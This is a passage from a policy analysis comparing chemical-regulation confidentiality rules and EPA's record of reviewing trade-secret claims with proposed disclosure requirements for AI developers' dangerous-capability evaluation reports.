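- marketing plans, product development and financial data.

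The chemical's name is not on this list, so it remains part of the study. Some companies wanted to exclude more details, but EPA refused in *Confidential Business Information Claims under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2023), partly because readers might need some of those details to interpret a study.

EDF and the American Chemistry Council both sued, for opposite reasons. EDF argued that a "study" is the whole document, so EPA had no right to exclude anything from it, and warned that the exclusions would make it harder for the public to judge a study's reliability. The Council was worried about companies further down the supply chain, which may know a chemical only by its accession number, a random public number that stands in for the secret name. The 2023 rule required such a company to claim secrecy for a name it did not know and substantiate the claim. If it failed, EPA could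 publish the name, even though the manufacturer had properly protected it.

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against EDF and for the Council in December 2024. *Environmental Defense Fund v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) held that a study consists of the evaluation of a chemical's effects and the data behind it, not everything in the same document. A detail does not become part of the evaluation just because readers would find it useful. The court also rejected EDF's argument that companies must justify again why a chemical's name should be secret as soon as the chemical goes on sale. On the Council's challenge, it struck down the rule as it applied to companies that report by accession number and do not know the chemical's name. Under the rule, such a company could have given away a competitor's secret by accident or on purpose.

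The judgment did not settle whether a manufacturer can hide the chemical's name in its own safety study. EPA's definitions still treated the name as part of the study in the summer of 2026, and the court's reasoning seems to support them, since nobody can evaluate a chemical's effects without knowing which chemical it is. The outcome is weaker on laboratories, because a chemical company may conceal that its own laboratory ran the test, which is one of the first things a sceptical reader would ask about.

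### What studies cost, and when disclosure takes property

Industry's best argument for keeping safety studies secret is financial. Bergeson, Roberts and Engler (2019), who advise chemical companies, point out that companies spend millions of dollars on these studies and that many countries now require such data before a chemical can be sold. A competitor with the full report could try to use it to enter those markets without paying for tests. Several companies often own a study jointly, under contracts that forbid publication unless the law requires it. Bergeson and her colleagues argue that companies will stop volunteering studies if EPA posts whatever it receives. They suggest redacted reports, detailed summaries written by EPA, or reading rooms where visitors can read a full study but not copy it.

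This is a good argument for protecting full reports but a poor one for hiding results, since REACH makes results public and still leaves companies a full report to sell. US pesticide law deals with copying more directly by separating the right to read a study from the right to use it. A competitor that relies on another company's data to register its own product generally has to pay for that data, and for some data it needs the owner's permission during the first ten years.

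In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court considered whether the government takes a company's property when it discloses the company's safety data. Monsanto said it had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it had given to the government under FIFRA, the federal pesticide law. When Congress opened such data to the public in 1978, the company sued under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property that it takes. The Court agreed that trade secrets can be property, but held that whether disclosure took that property depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted the data.

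| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No guarantee of secrecy, although officials kept data in confidence | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Secrecy for data the company had marked as trade secrets | Yes, and the company could seek compensation |
| From October 1978 | Disclosure of safety data, under published rules | No |

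After 1978, Monsanto knew the terms and could choose whether to submit data in return for permission to sell a pesticide. Even for data submitted in the years in between, the Court would not block disclosure, because the company could claim payment afterwards.

A legislature that wants a list for AI should therefore write it before developers hand over their results, and officials should be careful about promising secrecy until then. The Monsanto precedent is an imperfect fit because AI developers in the United States generally need no licence to release a model. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, a 2015 case about raisins, the Court said Monsanto had received a licence to sell dangerous chemicals, and it refused to treat the right to sell ordinary produce as a similar benefit. A developer could argue that releasing a model is more like selling produce, but that argument would be harder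 to make for a model that had just passed a threshold for biological weapons.

### A comparable list for AI

Two tests from chemical law help decide what belongs on such a list. EPA asks whether readers might need a detail to interpret the study, and the Court of Justice asks whether the detail lets the public check an official assessment. The items below pass both tests. The last column shows what a developer could still withhold.

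| Always public | Why readers need it | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model crossed the threshold, and how the company defined it | The company's choice of safeguards depends on it | The step-by-step threat model |
| The overall score and its margin of error | It shows how close the model came | Questions, answers and scores by topic |
| The comparison group, its tools and its results | A score means little alone | Participants' names |
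| The safeguards active in the test | Refusals can make a capable model look weak | Ways to get past the safeguards |
| Who designed, ran and graded the test | Readers can judge how independent it was | Names of individual staff |

Because tests are often inconclusive, the threshold entry should require a company to state that the model crossed the threshold, that it did not, or that the company could not rule out that it had. Otherwise a company could add safeguards "as a precaution" and never say what it had found.

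The comparison group matters just as much. In the laboratory trial with novices, about as many people succeeded without AI as with it, but a reader who saw only the successes with AI would take them as a warning. A developer that tested a model both with and without refusal training should also publish both scores. The score with refusal training is closer to what an ordinary customer would get, and the score without it is closer to what a thief or a skilled jailbreaker might get.

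Companies should never leave out one of these items because disclosing it would harm them commercially. Disclosure also helps competitors less than it does for chemicals. A competitor can use a toxicity study to help get its own product approved, but it can't use another company's benchmark score to show that its own model is safe. A competitor might want to copy the test itself, but companies can keep the questions private under this list.

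The last column needs limits too. TSCA's exception for manufacturing processes is a useful model because it covers only details that would disclose a process. An AI version could cover only details that would help someone carry out an attack or defeat a safeguard. Denison complained that EPA took companies' word that a detail would disclose a process, and asked it to demand facts. AI developers should also have to give facts to a reviewer who can see the passage they want to withhold.

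A list like this covers only tests that someone has run. A developer that expects a bad result could avoid publishing it by not testing, and some companies in the Future of Life Institute's comparison had disclosed no dangerous-capability tests. TSCA avoids part of this problem because EPA can order a company to test a chemical. An AI law that made results public without requiring tests would put careful developers at a disadvantage.

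### When the result itself is hazardous

The most serious objection to the list is that even a bare result can be an attention hazard, meaning that it can alert malicious people to a danger they could exploit. Chemical disclosure law has no exception for such hazards. EPA and its European counterparts publish toxicity results even though these could help a poisoner choose a poison, and under TSCA and FIFRA a serious danger is a reason to disclose more. This makes sense for chemicals because workers and neighbours can use the information to protect themselves, and poisons are easy to find anyway. Members of the public can do much less to protect themselves against a biological weapon, and far more people could die.

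The objection is weak for most items on the list, because an attacker gains almost nothing from knowing who graded a test or which experts took it. Only the threshold result and the score can be hazardous.

Requiring a developer to publish the result before it releases the model removes much of that hazard, because attackers can't get the model yet. It also lets everyone else object while the company can still change its plans. However, thieves can learn from early publication which unreleased model is worth stealing, so the developer should secure the weights before publishing.

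Developers could publish test scores as ranges instead of exact figures. TSCA lets EPA publish production volumes as ranges when the exact total would reveal a secret, and REACH uses ranges such as 10 to 100 tonnes. A developer could report that a model scored "above the average expert" instead of giving a percentage. As with other redactions, the developer would have to set the ranges before the test and use them regardless of the result. Ranges also make it harder to see how quickly models are improving, so the developer should still give the government the exact score.

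When someone discovers a dangerous ability in a downloadable model with weak safeguards after its release, a short delay in naming the model can be justified if defenders use the time, for instance to warn companies that sell synthetic DNA. The developer should not decide on the delay itself, because it also benefits from the silence. A government reviewer with access to the full result could approve a delay for a fixed period. When the period ends, the model's name and the result should become public unless the reviewer gives new reasons for waiting.

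## How often confidentiality claims fail when regulators check them

Disclosure lists, outside reviewers and deadlines are worth running only if companies would otherwise keep secrets they aren't entitled to. EPA has checked chemical companies' confidentiality claims in three ways since 1990. The share of checked claims that failed ranges from about 9% to nearly 100%, and much of that variation comes from how EPA chose the claims and counted the results.

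### The challenges of 1990 to 1992

During TSCA's first decade, EPA accepted the vast majority of confidentiality claims without examining them. In August 1990 it began a programme to review claims and challenge those that looked unjustified. *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994), an audit by Congress's investigative agency, the General Accounting Office, reports that EPA reviewed 351 health and safety studies between September 1990 and May 1991 and challenged the claims in 77 of them (22%). The company amended its claim in all 77 cases. By September 1992, companies had amended or withdrawn more than 600 claims after EPA asked about them.

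The 22% is the share of studies that EPA challenged, not the share of claims that were unjustified, and GAO does not state how many of the 351 studies contained a claim. Hampshire Research Associates, a consultancy that EPA hired to study the problem, found that companies made claims in more than 20% of health and safety studies. If the 351 studies were typical, perhaps seventy or eighty contained claims, and EPA challenged nearly all of them. If EPA selected only studies with claims, it left 78% of them unchallenged. Denison's *Worse than we thought* fits the higher failure rate better, because it describes EPA as challenging every claim in a significant number of submissions.

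An amended claim may still have been partly or wholly valid. According to Denison, some companies dropped their claims and others only narrowed them, so a company that had marked a whole study secret to protect one line counts the same as a company with nothing to protect. A company might also give up a valid claim because defending it would cost more than the secret was worth. That is less plausible for the names of chemicals. An article in the Chemical Regulation Reporter ranked these names among the industry's most valuable intellectual property, although companies often can't patent them. If many of the 77 claims had protected secrets that valuable, at least one company would probably have refused to amend its claim.

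### What companies had marked secret

Hampshire's 1992 report drew on EPA's internal records from 1979 to 1990. According to Denison, who obtained a copy in 2010, companies claimed that some information was confidential in more than 90% of their notices about new chemicals. They also did so in more than a quarter of their notices of substantial risk, and in four-fifths of those they hid the chemical's name.

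Confidentiality claims became more common. Companies hid the chemical's name in about 70% of new-chemical notices from 1979 to 1982, and in 92% by 1990. The share of substantial-risk notices with any claim rose from 15–18% in the mid-1980s to 48% in 1990. Denison thinks companies learned that nobody would object, although EPA had also stopped asking for reasons up front in 1982.

These figures include justified claims, and many of the claims for new chemicals are justified. A company that has not yet launched a product has an obvious reason to hide its name, since competitors could otherwise see what it is researching and how far it has got. The trend in risk notices is more suspicious, because it is hard to see why information about dangerous chemicals would have become nearly three times as commercially sensitive in five or six years.

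Hampshire also found, according to GAO's summary, that companies had claimed confidentiality for facts from newspaper articles, their own annual reports and EPA's public register of toxic releases. One company sent EPA a draft study of workers who had handled certain chemicals for long periods. It claimed that its own name, the union's name, the plant locations and the chemicals were confidential, although it had already given the study to the union and all the relevant information was public. It dropped every claim after EPA contacted it.

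Other claims seem to have been meant to avoid bad publicity. In one notice of substantial risk, a company hid both its own name and the chemical's. When EPA asked why, the company replied that the health effect was "highly unusual" and that it wanted to do more research first, to avoid "premature and possibly unnecessary concern". The company may well have been sincere, but its reason had nothing to do with trade secrets, and Congress had required these notices so that warnings would arrive before the research was complete. An AI developer whose model scored surprisingly high on a biological-weapons test could give almost the same explanation, and could add that the result was hazardous.

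EPA invited comments on Hampshire's report, and all twelve commenters from the chemical industry were sceptical of it. They argued that companies submit information under TSCA to help EPA regulate chemicals, not so that EPA can pass it on to other organisations. Yet most accepted the basic finding that companies made improper claims. They suggested workshops and newsletters to explain the rules, which implies that they thought the cause was ignorance. For example, Paul Wright, a lawyer at Dow Chemical, said some companies had not realised that they could claim a single word or sentence as confidential, so they claimed the whole document.

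Ignorance could explain why companies claimed too much, but not why one wanted to avoid concern about an unusual health effect. Hampshire was not entirely neutral either. A researcher on an oral history of TSCA commented under Denison's article that Hampshire's founder had worked in EPA's toxic substances office and helped to propose the register of toxic releases. The report held up that disclosure scheme as a better model. But the report's strongest evidence is that the companies themselves backed down, which does not depend on Hampshire's judgment.

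### Fourteen challenges a year

The programme shrank after the early 1990s. GAO reported in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that about 95% of new-chemical notices contained some information that the company claimed as confidential. The EPA official in charge of challenges told GAO that the agency challenged about 14 claims a year and that companies withdrew nearly all of those it challenged.

The failure rate was close to 100%, but EPA had picked these claims because it already suspected them. It concentrated on health and safety studies of chemicals in current use, where it thought a claim was both likely to be improper and important to the public. The result suggests that EPA's staff could recognise bad claims, but it can't be used to estimate how many they never examined, and GAO noted that EPA had no data on that number.

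EPA told GAO that it lacked the staff to do more. According to Denison, to challenge a single claim, EPA had to ask the company for its reasons, assess them, and ask it to consent to release. If the company refused, EPA's lawyers had to approve a formal denial, and the company then had 30 days to go to court. Companies were meanwhile filing about 1,500 new-chemical notices a year. Some of the claims that got through were weak. In January 2010, EPA announced that it planned to reject secrecy claims for the names of chemicals in studies showing a substantial risk when those names were already on its public inventory.

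### Compulsory reviews since 2016

Congress's 2016 amendments to TSCA took away much of EPA's discretion over which claims to check. EPA must now review claims that a chemical's name is confidential once the chemical is offered commercially, and at least a quarter of most other claims. To reach that quarter, EPA reviews every fourth submission that contains such claims, whether or not anything looks wrong. These reviews are a much better basis for estimating how often companies overclaim than a list of suspicious cases.

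EPA was slow to start reviewing confidentiality claims. Schwarz and Denison (2018) requested the public files on about 70 new chemicals and complained that EPA had pervasively failed to make companies substantiate their claims, and apparently had not reviewed them. In 2019 EPA began to publish statistics, which the National Law Review reproduced. EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* covers cases received up to April 1, 2025, and an earlier version stops at October 1, 2024.

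| Outcome | Cases received by June 2019 | By October 2024 | By April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reviewed claims approved | 523 | 6,333 | 6,483 |
| Denied | 15 | 2,846 | 3,042 |
| Some approved, some denied | 34 | 1,050 | 1,168 |
| Total decided | 572 | 10,229 | 10,693 |
| Share that failed at least in part | 9% | 38% | 39% |
| All claims withdrawn by the company (not in the total) | 415 | 570 | 573 |

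Ten of the 15 denials in the 2019 column were still open to appeal. The 39% in the last column is a share of decided cases, not all submitted cases. EPA's April 2025 table lists 17,364 cases as under review. That figure must be a mistake or reflect a different way of counting, because with it the rows add up to nearly 35,000 cases, while the table gives a total of 25,027. The October 2024 table had 7,121 cases under review. TSCA gives EPA 90 days to decide, so the backlog is itself a problem, and the undecided cases could raise or lower the failure rate.

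### Why denials went from rare to common

The apparent increase in failures after 2019 becomes a slight fall if withdrawn claims count as failures. By June 2019, companies had withdrawn all their claims in 415 cases, 28 times the number of denials. With withdrawals included, 47% of the cases in the 2019 column failed at least in part, compared with 42% in the April 2025 column. This suggests that the apparent increase doesn't reflect chemical companies becoming much less honest or EPA becoming much stricter.

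A change in how EPA handled missing paperwork may explain why denials replaced withdrawals. Until the summer of 2019, a company that had left out its written reasons, or another required part of a claim, received a notice and had 30 days to fix the claim. Some companies presumably decided then that the claim wasn't worth the trouble and withdrew it. EPA's *New Policy on TSCA CBI Notices of Deficiency* (2019) ended this correction period. Instead, EPA would tell the company that its claim was invalid and that the agency might release the information without further notice. EPA has since restored a shorter correction period of ten business days, described in its *Deficient TSCA CBI Submissions*, after which it goes ahead with its review and may deny the claim.

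The timing is consistent with the policy having caused the increase, but does not prove it. An unknown number of denials are for faulty paperwork rather than because the information didn't qualify as secret. According to EPA, one of the most common faults is that a company explains why the chemical's name should stay secret but forgets to give reasons for the other information it has marked. That other information may still have been a legitimate trade secret. EPA's summary table does not separate denials for missing paperwork from denials on the merits, but its downloadable list of decisions gives a brief reason for each one.

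EPA also changed how it counts cases. Since August 2021, most submissions that cover several chemicals have counted as one case per chemical. One badly prepared filing on forty chemicals could now produce forty denials instead of one. The number of failed cases is therefore a poor guide to the number of companies that overclaimed.

The rate also depends heavily on which cases EPA finishes in a given period. Between the October 2024 and April 2025 tables, EPA added about 464 decisions, and about 314 of them (68%) went at least partly against the company. These figures are approximate because they come from subtracting one table from the other, and EPA sometimes corrects its earlier figures. A rate that is 9% in one period and 68% in another can hardly be a stable measure of how companies behave.

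### Approvals can be wrong too

A low failure rate may also mean that the reviewer was lenient. When EPA published its first list of decisions in December 2019, Denison went through all 667. EPA had approved 91.3% in full, and for 608 of these approvals it gave the same one-sentence reason, that the company had met the legal requirements and adequately supported its claims. Except for claims about a chemical's name, readers could not tell what kind of information EPA had agreed to keep secret.

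The reasons for denial were just as brief. In the one Denison quotes, EPA said it had found some of the information in a public source. This is the easiest kind of overclaiming to catch, since a reviewer needs only a search engine. TSCA also requires a company to have a reasonable basis for believing that competitors can't readily work out the information by analysing the product. A court had ordered EPA in April 2019 to consider this, but none of the published reasons mentioned it.

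Denison then compared some of the approvals with EPA's public files. In one case, the company had submitted an eight-page safety data sheet, which warns people who handle a chemical about its dangers, but the public copy was a single blank page. The company had also blanked out a 14-page form on preventing pollution. In another case, the company hid its estimate of how much of the chemical it would release into the environment, and the public file contained no written reasons for the claim. EPA had approved all the claims in both cases.

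Denison worked for a group that wanted more disclosure, and EPA may have had unpublished reasons for its decisions. But it is hard to think of a trade secret that would require a company to hide every word of a safety data sheet. These examples suggest that the true rate of overclaiming in 2019 was higher than EPA's decisions implied, even before counting withdrawals. They don't show how much higher, because Denison did not select them at random.

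### What a failure rate can and cannot measure

Even a perfect review would not have measured overclaiming in general, because TSCA exempts some kinds of information, such as customers' names, from both substantiation and routine review. By April 2025, EPA had set aside 4,006 cases because all their claims were exempt. The exempt claims include some of the most conventional trade secrets, so the failure rate for all claims may be lower than the rate for those EPA reviews.

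Review probably also discourages companies from overclaiming. A company has a reason to claim less if it knows that EPA will check any claim to keep a chemical's name confidential and has a one-in-four chance of checking any other claim. If so, the failure rate under the current system underestimates how often companies would overclaim if nobody checked.

The failure rate also counts every case equally, whether the company tried to hide a telephone number or a cancer study, even though a high failure rate for trivial details would matter less than a low one for safety results. EPA points out that the same fact can deserve different treatment in different documents. For example, a company's name may be a valid secret in a risk notice about a chemical that is not yet on sale, but an invalid one in a production report on a chemical that everyone knows the company makes.

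Comparisons between countries have a similar weakness. For its 1994 report, GAO visited Canada, Germany and Sweden and found that all three generally barred confidentiality claims for more kinds of information than the United States did. Sweden generally accepted claims only for a chemical's identity and some business facts, such as production volume, and companies had to submit evidence that disclosure would hurt them. Germany also required evidence of possible harm. GAO didn't compare the countries' rejection rates, but these rules would affect them. If companies can claim only a few things and must show evidence of harm, officials could reject few claims because companies make few bad ones.

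### Using the evidence for AI

When EPA checked companies' confidentiality claims, it repeatedly found a substantial number that the companies could not or would not defend, including some for facts that were already public and some for facts that were embarrassing. There is no obvious reason to expect AI developers to be more restrained, especially in voluntary reports where nobody outside the company may have seen the original text. But a figure such as 39% should not be applied to the blacked-out passages in an AI model report, because it comes from one agency applying one law, mostly to commercial secrets, and it counts careless paperwork along with claims that had no merit.

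The check for public sources would carry over to AI fairly easily. If a developer withholds its elicitation method as a trade secret but has already described it in a research paper, the claim fails. The check is less decisive for hazardous information, because a reviewer who finds each fact online would still have to judge what the passage adds by combining them.

An AI regulator should never reject a confidentiality claim for hazardous details just because paperwork is missing. A chemical company that misses a ten-day deadline may lose a trade secret, which is harsh but tolerable. But a regulator should not publish a laboratory protocol because an AI developer missed a deadline. It could instead fine the developer, or delay the model's release until the developer has given its reasons for the claim.

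AI regulators would have far fewer cases to check than EPA, which faced about 25,000 in less than nine years. Perhaps a dozen companies develop the most capable models, and each publishes a few long reports a year. A small team of specialists could check every redaction in those reports. If the team couldn't check them all, it should check a random sample as well as any that look suspicious, because EPA's 14 challenges a year repeatedly succeeded but didn't show how common invalid claims were overall.

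The team should also publish its results in more detail than EPA's summary table provides. It should separately count claims that were withdrawn, failed for lack of paperwork, or failed on the merits, and sort them by the reason the developer gave and the kind of detail it withheld. Readers could not tell from a single percentage whether a developer had forgotten to fill in a form or had tried to hide that its model crossed a threshold.

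## Rules that reduce unjustified claims

Catching an unjustified confidentiality claim takes regulators' staff time, and the public loses the information if nobody catches it, so it is best if the company never makes the claim. The 2016 amendments to TSCA changed what a company must do to make and keep a claim. EPA wrote the detailed procedures in its 2023 rule, which it expected to reduce unnecessary and unsupported claims.

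### Making a claim

Since 2016, a company has had to claim confidentiality when it submits the information. Title 15 of the U.S. Code requires the company to state that it has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, that no other federal law requires disclosure, that it has a reasonable basis to conclude that disclosure would probably do substantial harm to its competitive position, and that it has a reasonable basis to believe others can't readily discover the information through reverse engineering. To hide a chemical's name, the company must also supply a generic name that describes the chemical's structure as specifically as it can without revealing the secret part.

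The company must then substantiate the claim by giving written reasons for it. In 1982, EPA stopped asking for reasons up front, but Congress later restored that requirement for most claims. The main exemptions cover manufacturing processes, sales information, customers and suppliers, the make-up of mixtures, specific uses, production volumes, and the names of chemicals not yet on sale.

The 2023 rule set standard questions that companies must answer to justify a confidentiality claim. One asks how disclosure would harm the company's competitive position. Another asks whether the information is already public, and a company that fails to mention a relevant patent in its answer is more likely to lose its claim. EPA's *Frequent Questions about TSCA CBI* warns that merely asserting a loss of competitive advantage is not enough, because the agency wants facts specific to the case. For instance,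 a company that keeps a product's purity confidential would have to explain how a competitor could use that information.

An authorised company official must certify that the statement and the reasons are true and correct. This gives one identifiable person a motive to ask colleagues whether the claim is justified. The effect may be weaker in practice, because most of EPA's electronic forms insert the certification automatically and the official only has to click to accept it.

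The 2023 rule also required electronic filing for nearly all submissions with confidentiality claims. Most forms have a confidentiality box beside each field, so a company has to mark individual items. That should make it harder to claim a whole document as confidential out of ignorance, as some companies did in the 1990s. Study reports and other attachments have no such boxes, so the company must supply a public copy with the confidential parts removed.

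### Review, denial and appeal

EPA must review every claim for the name of a chemical already on sale and at least 25% of most other claims, and it has 90 days to approve or deny each one. When it picks that 25%, EPA leaves out amendments and some early enquiries from companies because it expects them to contain few claims or to repeat claims made elsewhere.

If EPA misses the 90-day deadline, the claim stays in force. This keeps companies from losing valid secrets through the agency's delay, but any delay also benefits companies with weak claims.

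When EPA denies a claim, it must give written reasons and normally wait 30 days before releasing the information. The company can sue during that time, and EPA generally can't release anything until the court rules. The wait is 15 days if disclosure is necessary to protect people from an unreasonable risk, and EPA doesn't have to give notice if the harm is imminent and substantial. EPA proposed a formal process for reconsidering denials but dropped it after some commenters said it was biased, open-ended and not transparent.

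A lawsuit can delay even a limited disclosure. In a case that the Environmental Defense Fund brought in 2020, a court ordered EPA to hand over about 84 unredacted new-chemical notices by March 23, 2026, under a protective order restricting their use. *EPA Prepares For TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns And Litigation* (Boucher, 2026) reports that the chemical company Arkema sued ten days before the deadline to stop the disclosure, and that EPA then sought a stay and did not produce the notices. The court moved the deadline to July 24. In its alert *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), Beveridge & Diamond, a law firm that advises chemical companies, said it expected another delay.

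Congress did less about older claims. It ordered a review of all claims for the names of chemicals still in commercial use, but EPA generally can't demand reasons for claims covering other information it received before June 22, 2016, unless it has a specific trigger, such as a Freedom of Information Act request or a reasonable basis to believe that the claim is invalid. Many claims that companies made without giving reasons are therefore still in force.

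### Do written reasons reduce claims?

The history of new-chemical notices suggests that requiring companies to justify secrecy claims when they file them reduces unjustified claims. According to Hampshire's figures, companies hid the chemical's name in about 70% of notices from 1979 to 1982, when they had to give reasons up front. EPA dropped that requirement in 1982, and by 1990 the share had risen to 92%.

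The timing fits, but there was no comparison group, and other things changed in those years. Companies were learning that EPA accepted almost every claim, so they might have claimed more even if they still had to write reasons. In notices of substantial risk, most of the increase came after the mid-1980s, which learning explains better than a 1982 decision does. The industry may also have been developing more speciality chemicals, whose names are more valuable to keep secret. Even when companies had to give reasons, most still claimed the name as secret, often rightly.

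Congress did not undo the 1982 change for these claims. Until a new chemical goes on sale, a company can still keep the chemical's name secret in a new-chemical notice without giving reasons.

The second comparison is a 1986 law that requires factories to report how much of certain listed chemicals they release into the environment. A company can keep only the chemical's name secret. To do so, it must submit signed reasons with its report, and a frivolous claim can lead to a $25,000 fine. In 1988, companies filed more than 70,000 reports and made 23 confidentiality claims, or about one for every 3,000 reports.

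Much of the contrast with new-chemical notices comes from the kind of information companies report. The release law covers well-known chemicals on a published list, and competitors can often guess which factories use them, while a new-chemical notice describes something that nobody sells yet. So companies would have made far fewer claims on the release forms even if the rules had been the same.

A fairer test would compare how companies treat the same facts under both laws. Hampshire came close to this when it found that companies had claimed confidentiality under TSCA for facts that were in the public register of toxic releases. The facts' commercial value can't explain the difference, because the facts were the same. The other law's stricter rules might explain it, although some companies may have marked their TSCA filings carelessly.

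The four statements that TSCA has required since 2016 closely resemble the four things a company must show under the release law to keep a chemical's name secret. But Congress did not copy that law's fine for frivolous claims.

### When a false claim pays

A simple calculation shows why the missing fine matters. Suppose a company gains an amount B by hiding something that doesn't qualify for secrecy. With probability p, a reviewer checks the claim and rejects it, and the company pays a penalty F. With probability 1 − p, nobody checks and the company keeps B. On average, the false claim pays when

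(1 − p)B > pF

The penalty therefore has to exceed B(1 − p)/p to deter the company. If p is 0.25, as for most claims under TSCA, the penalty has to be more than three times the gain. Without a penalty, the company can expect to gain from a false claim whenever review is uncertain.

TSCA has almost no penalty for unjustified claims. When the EPA denies a claim, the usual result is that the public gets information it should have had from the start. A false certification might fall under the law's general penalties, which the U.S. Code sets at up to $37,500 per violation, but it is hard to prove that a company official had no "reasonable basis" for predicting competitive harm. With a one-in-four chance of review, a fine of that size would deter only claims worth less than $12,500 to the company. By contrast, an EPA employee who deliberately leaks a protected secret can go to prison for up to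 a year.

The narrow grounds for claims and the familiarity of the chemicals probably did more than the fine to keep the number of claims on toxic-release forms low. By the same calculation, a $25,000 fine with a one-in-four chance of review would deter only claims worth less than about $8,300.

The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every false claim they check. If they miss some, p is the share of claims they check multiplied by the share of false claims they recognise when checking.

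| Share of claims checked | Share of false claims recognised when checked | p | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 0.25 | More than 3B |
| 25% | 50% | 0.125 | More than 7B |
| 100% | 50% | 0.5 | More than B |
| 100% | 90% | 0.9 | More than 0.11B |

If competent reviewers check every claim, the penalty needed to deter unjustified claims falls to a small fraction of the gain from making them. Checking every claim is feasible for AI, where there are few reports, but not for the EPA.

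A company can also profit from a claim that fails. Under TSCA, a false claim can stay in place for the 90 days of review and the 30 days before EPA releases the information, even if EPA is on time and nobody sues. Four months matter little for a chemical sold for decades, but Anthropic has published model reports only about two months apart, so a review that began with one report could end after a newer model had come out. An AI regulator would need to finish its review before the model's release, or the company could keep most of the benefit of a false claim.

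A penalty of four or eight times the gain would deter many false claims but few honest ones, at least when the secret is valuable to the company itself. Suppose EPA checks a quarter of claims and wrongly rejects 5% of the valid ones it checks. An honest company would then pay the penalty on one claim in eighty, so claiming would still be worthwhile on average unless the penalty was more than 79 times the value of the secret.

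### Costs and failures

The rules have cost companies little. EPA estimated that the 2023 rule would add a total of 2,945 hours and $272,804 to the existing costs of about 1,100 companies in its first year, or roughly $250 each, and then about $46,000 a year in total. Some commenters thought EPA had underestimated the work of entering study results into standard templates, but they gave no figures of their own.

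The main problem for EPA is delay. EPA made about 464 decisions in the six months after October 2024. At that pace, it would take more than seven years to clear the 7,121 cases waiting at the start of that period. Companies will withdraw some of those claims, and EPA may speed up, but a review that takes seven years does little good when the claim expires after ten. EPA may also have fewer people to do the work. According to Beveridge & Diamond, EPA planned in its April 2026 budget request to cut the equivalent of about 61 full-time staff working on TSCA.

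Electronic filing has had its own problems. In 2020, companies had technical trouble submitting their periodic reports on chemical production, and EPA had to extend the deadline. EPA blamed many of the faults on very large files arriving at about the same time. Each electronic filing also has a passphrase that EPA can't recover or reset. A company that loses it has to ask EPA for a copy of its own submission, and the person who chose the passphrase may have left years ago. EPA advises companies to keep a restricted list of passphrases and to use e-mail addresses that several people can read.

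Poor substantiations are harder to fix with software. EPA lets companies reuse the same reasons for several claims, which saves work when the facts are the same. But companies can also easily paste one vague paragraph beside every claim in a document, and a reviewer still has to check that paragraph against each claim.

### The first claims expire

Most claims made since June 22, 2016 last ten years, so the first ones began to expire on June 22, 2026. A claim normally stays in place unless an official acts, but after ten years it lapses unless the company asks to keep it. EPA doesn't have to show that the claim was ever wrong.

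EPA's *CBI Claim Expiration* explains the procedure. EPA must warn the company at least 60 days before the claim expires, and the company must request an extension at least 30 days before expiration, explaining why it needs up to ten more years of secrecy. If EPA has given notice and the company misses its deadline, EPA may publish the information without another warning. A company can request any number of extensions, but it can't use them to add new claims or revive ones that EPA has denied.

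Claims for manufacturing processes, customers and production volumes are exempt from expiry as well as from substantiation. All claims for a chemical's name expire on the same date, which is set by the first approved claim that any company made after the 2016 amendments. A company that first claimed the name in 2024 may therefore have to defend it in 2026.

EPA must review every extension request rather than a 25% sample. It announced the first list of expiring claims on April 24, 2026. In *EPA Releases List of Expiring CBI Claims under TSCA*, Bergeson, Engler and colleagues (2026) counted 294 submissions on the list and estimated that more than 3,000 a year would follow, based on the list covering about five weeks. It covered 40 days, which would mean about 2,700 a year. Even this is more than twice the number of cases EPA had decided in an average year since 2016, although many companies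 may let their claims lapse.

According to Boucher, officials said they were "scrambling" to prepare the electronic system. Companies whose claims expired on June 22 had to file by May 23, about four weeks after the first list came out. EPA did not demonstrate the new form until May 6. EPA tries to notify the original submitter directly, but the contact details may be ten years old, so it also publishes the names of companies with expiring claims.

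Little is known yet about what happened to the first claims. The Beveridge & Diamond alert, first published a week after the first expiry date, confirmed that claims had begun to expire and that EPA was sending notices. It did not report how many companies had asked for extensions, how many EPA had granted, or what information had become public. Those numbers would be the first real evidence on whether expiry removes unjustified claims.

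There is already reason to doubt that expiry will remove many unjustified claims. According to EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026), a company that wants to extend a claim for anything other than a chemical's name can ask the agency to rely on the reasons in its original submission, and the form then doesn't let the company update them. Reasons from 2016 can't show that the information is still secret in 2026. Bergeson and colleagues, who advise chemical companies, note that reusing earlier reasons may save significant effort. If EPA routinely accepts old reasons, expiry will remove forgotten claims but hardly test the others.

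Companies also keep their protection when EPA is late with its notice or review, because EPA will not release the information until it has completed the overdue step. A backlog of extension requests could therefore keep claims in force well past their tenth year.

### Adapting the rules to hazardous information

The early steps would suit an AI developer's hazard claims with few changes. The developer should mark each item separately, say that it is withholding the item because of the hazard, and give specific reasons. Competitive harm is irrelevant here, so the questions would instead need to cover what an attacker could do with the passage, how much of it is already public, and whether a more general description would be safe to publish. The answers may be hazardous themselves, so the regulator should keep them confidential.

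A scientist who has read the passage and a senior executive should both certify a hazard claim. The scientist can certify that the danger is real but may not know why the company left out something else on the same page, so the executive should certify that the company is not using the claim to hide an embarrassing result.

TSCA's approach fits worst when a claim is denied, because publication can't be undone. Suppose publishing a harmless passage is worth V to readers, publishing a hazardous one does harm L, and the reviewer thinks there is a probability h that the passage is hazardous. Publication is worthwhile only if (1 − h)V > hL. If the harm would be 100 times the benefit, the reviewer should release the passage only if h is below about 1%. The ratio could be far higher for a weapons protocol, so a reviewer will often have to keep a passage secret even though the company's reasons are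 unconvincing.

Under TSCA, the main risk to a company that makes an unjustified claim is that EPA will publish the information. An AI regulator could seldom use that threat, so it would have to rely on penalties. A fixed fine of $25,000 or $37,500 would not deter a company that gains weeks of sales by hiding a bad result. Delaying the model's release until the company corrects its report would cost the company much more, and the cost would rise with the model's value.

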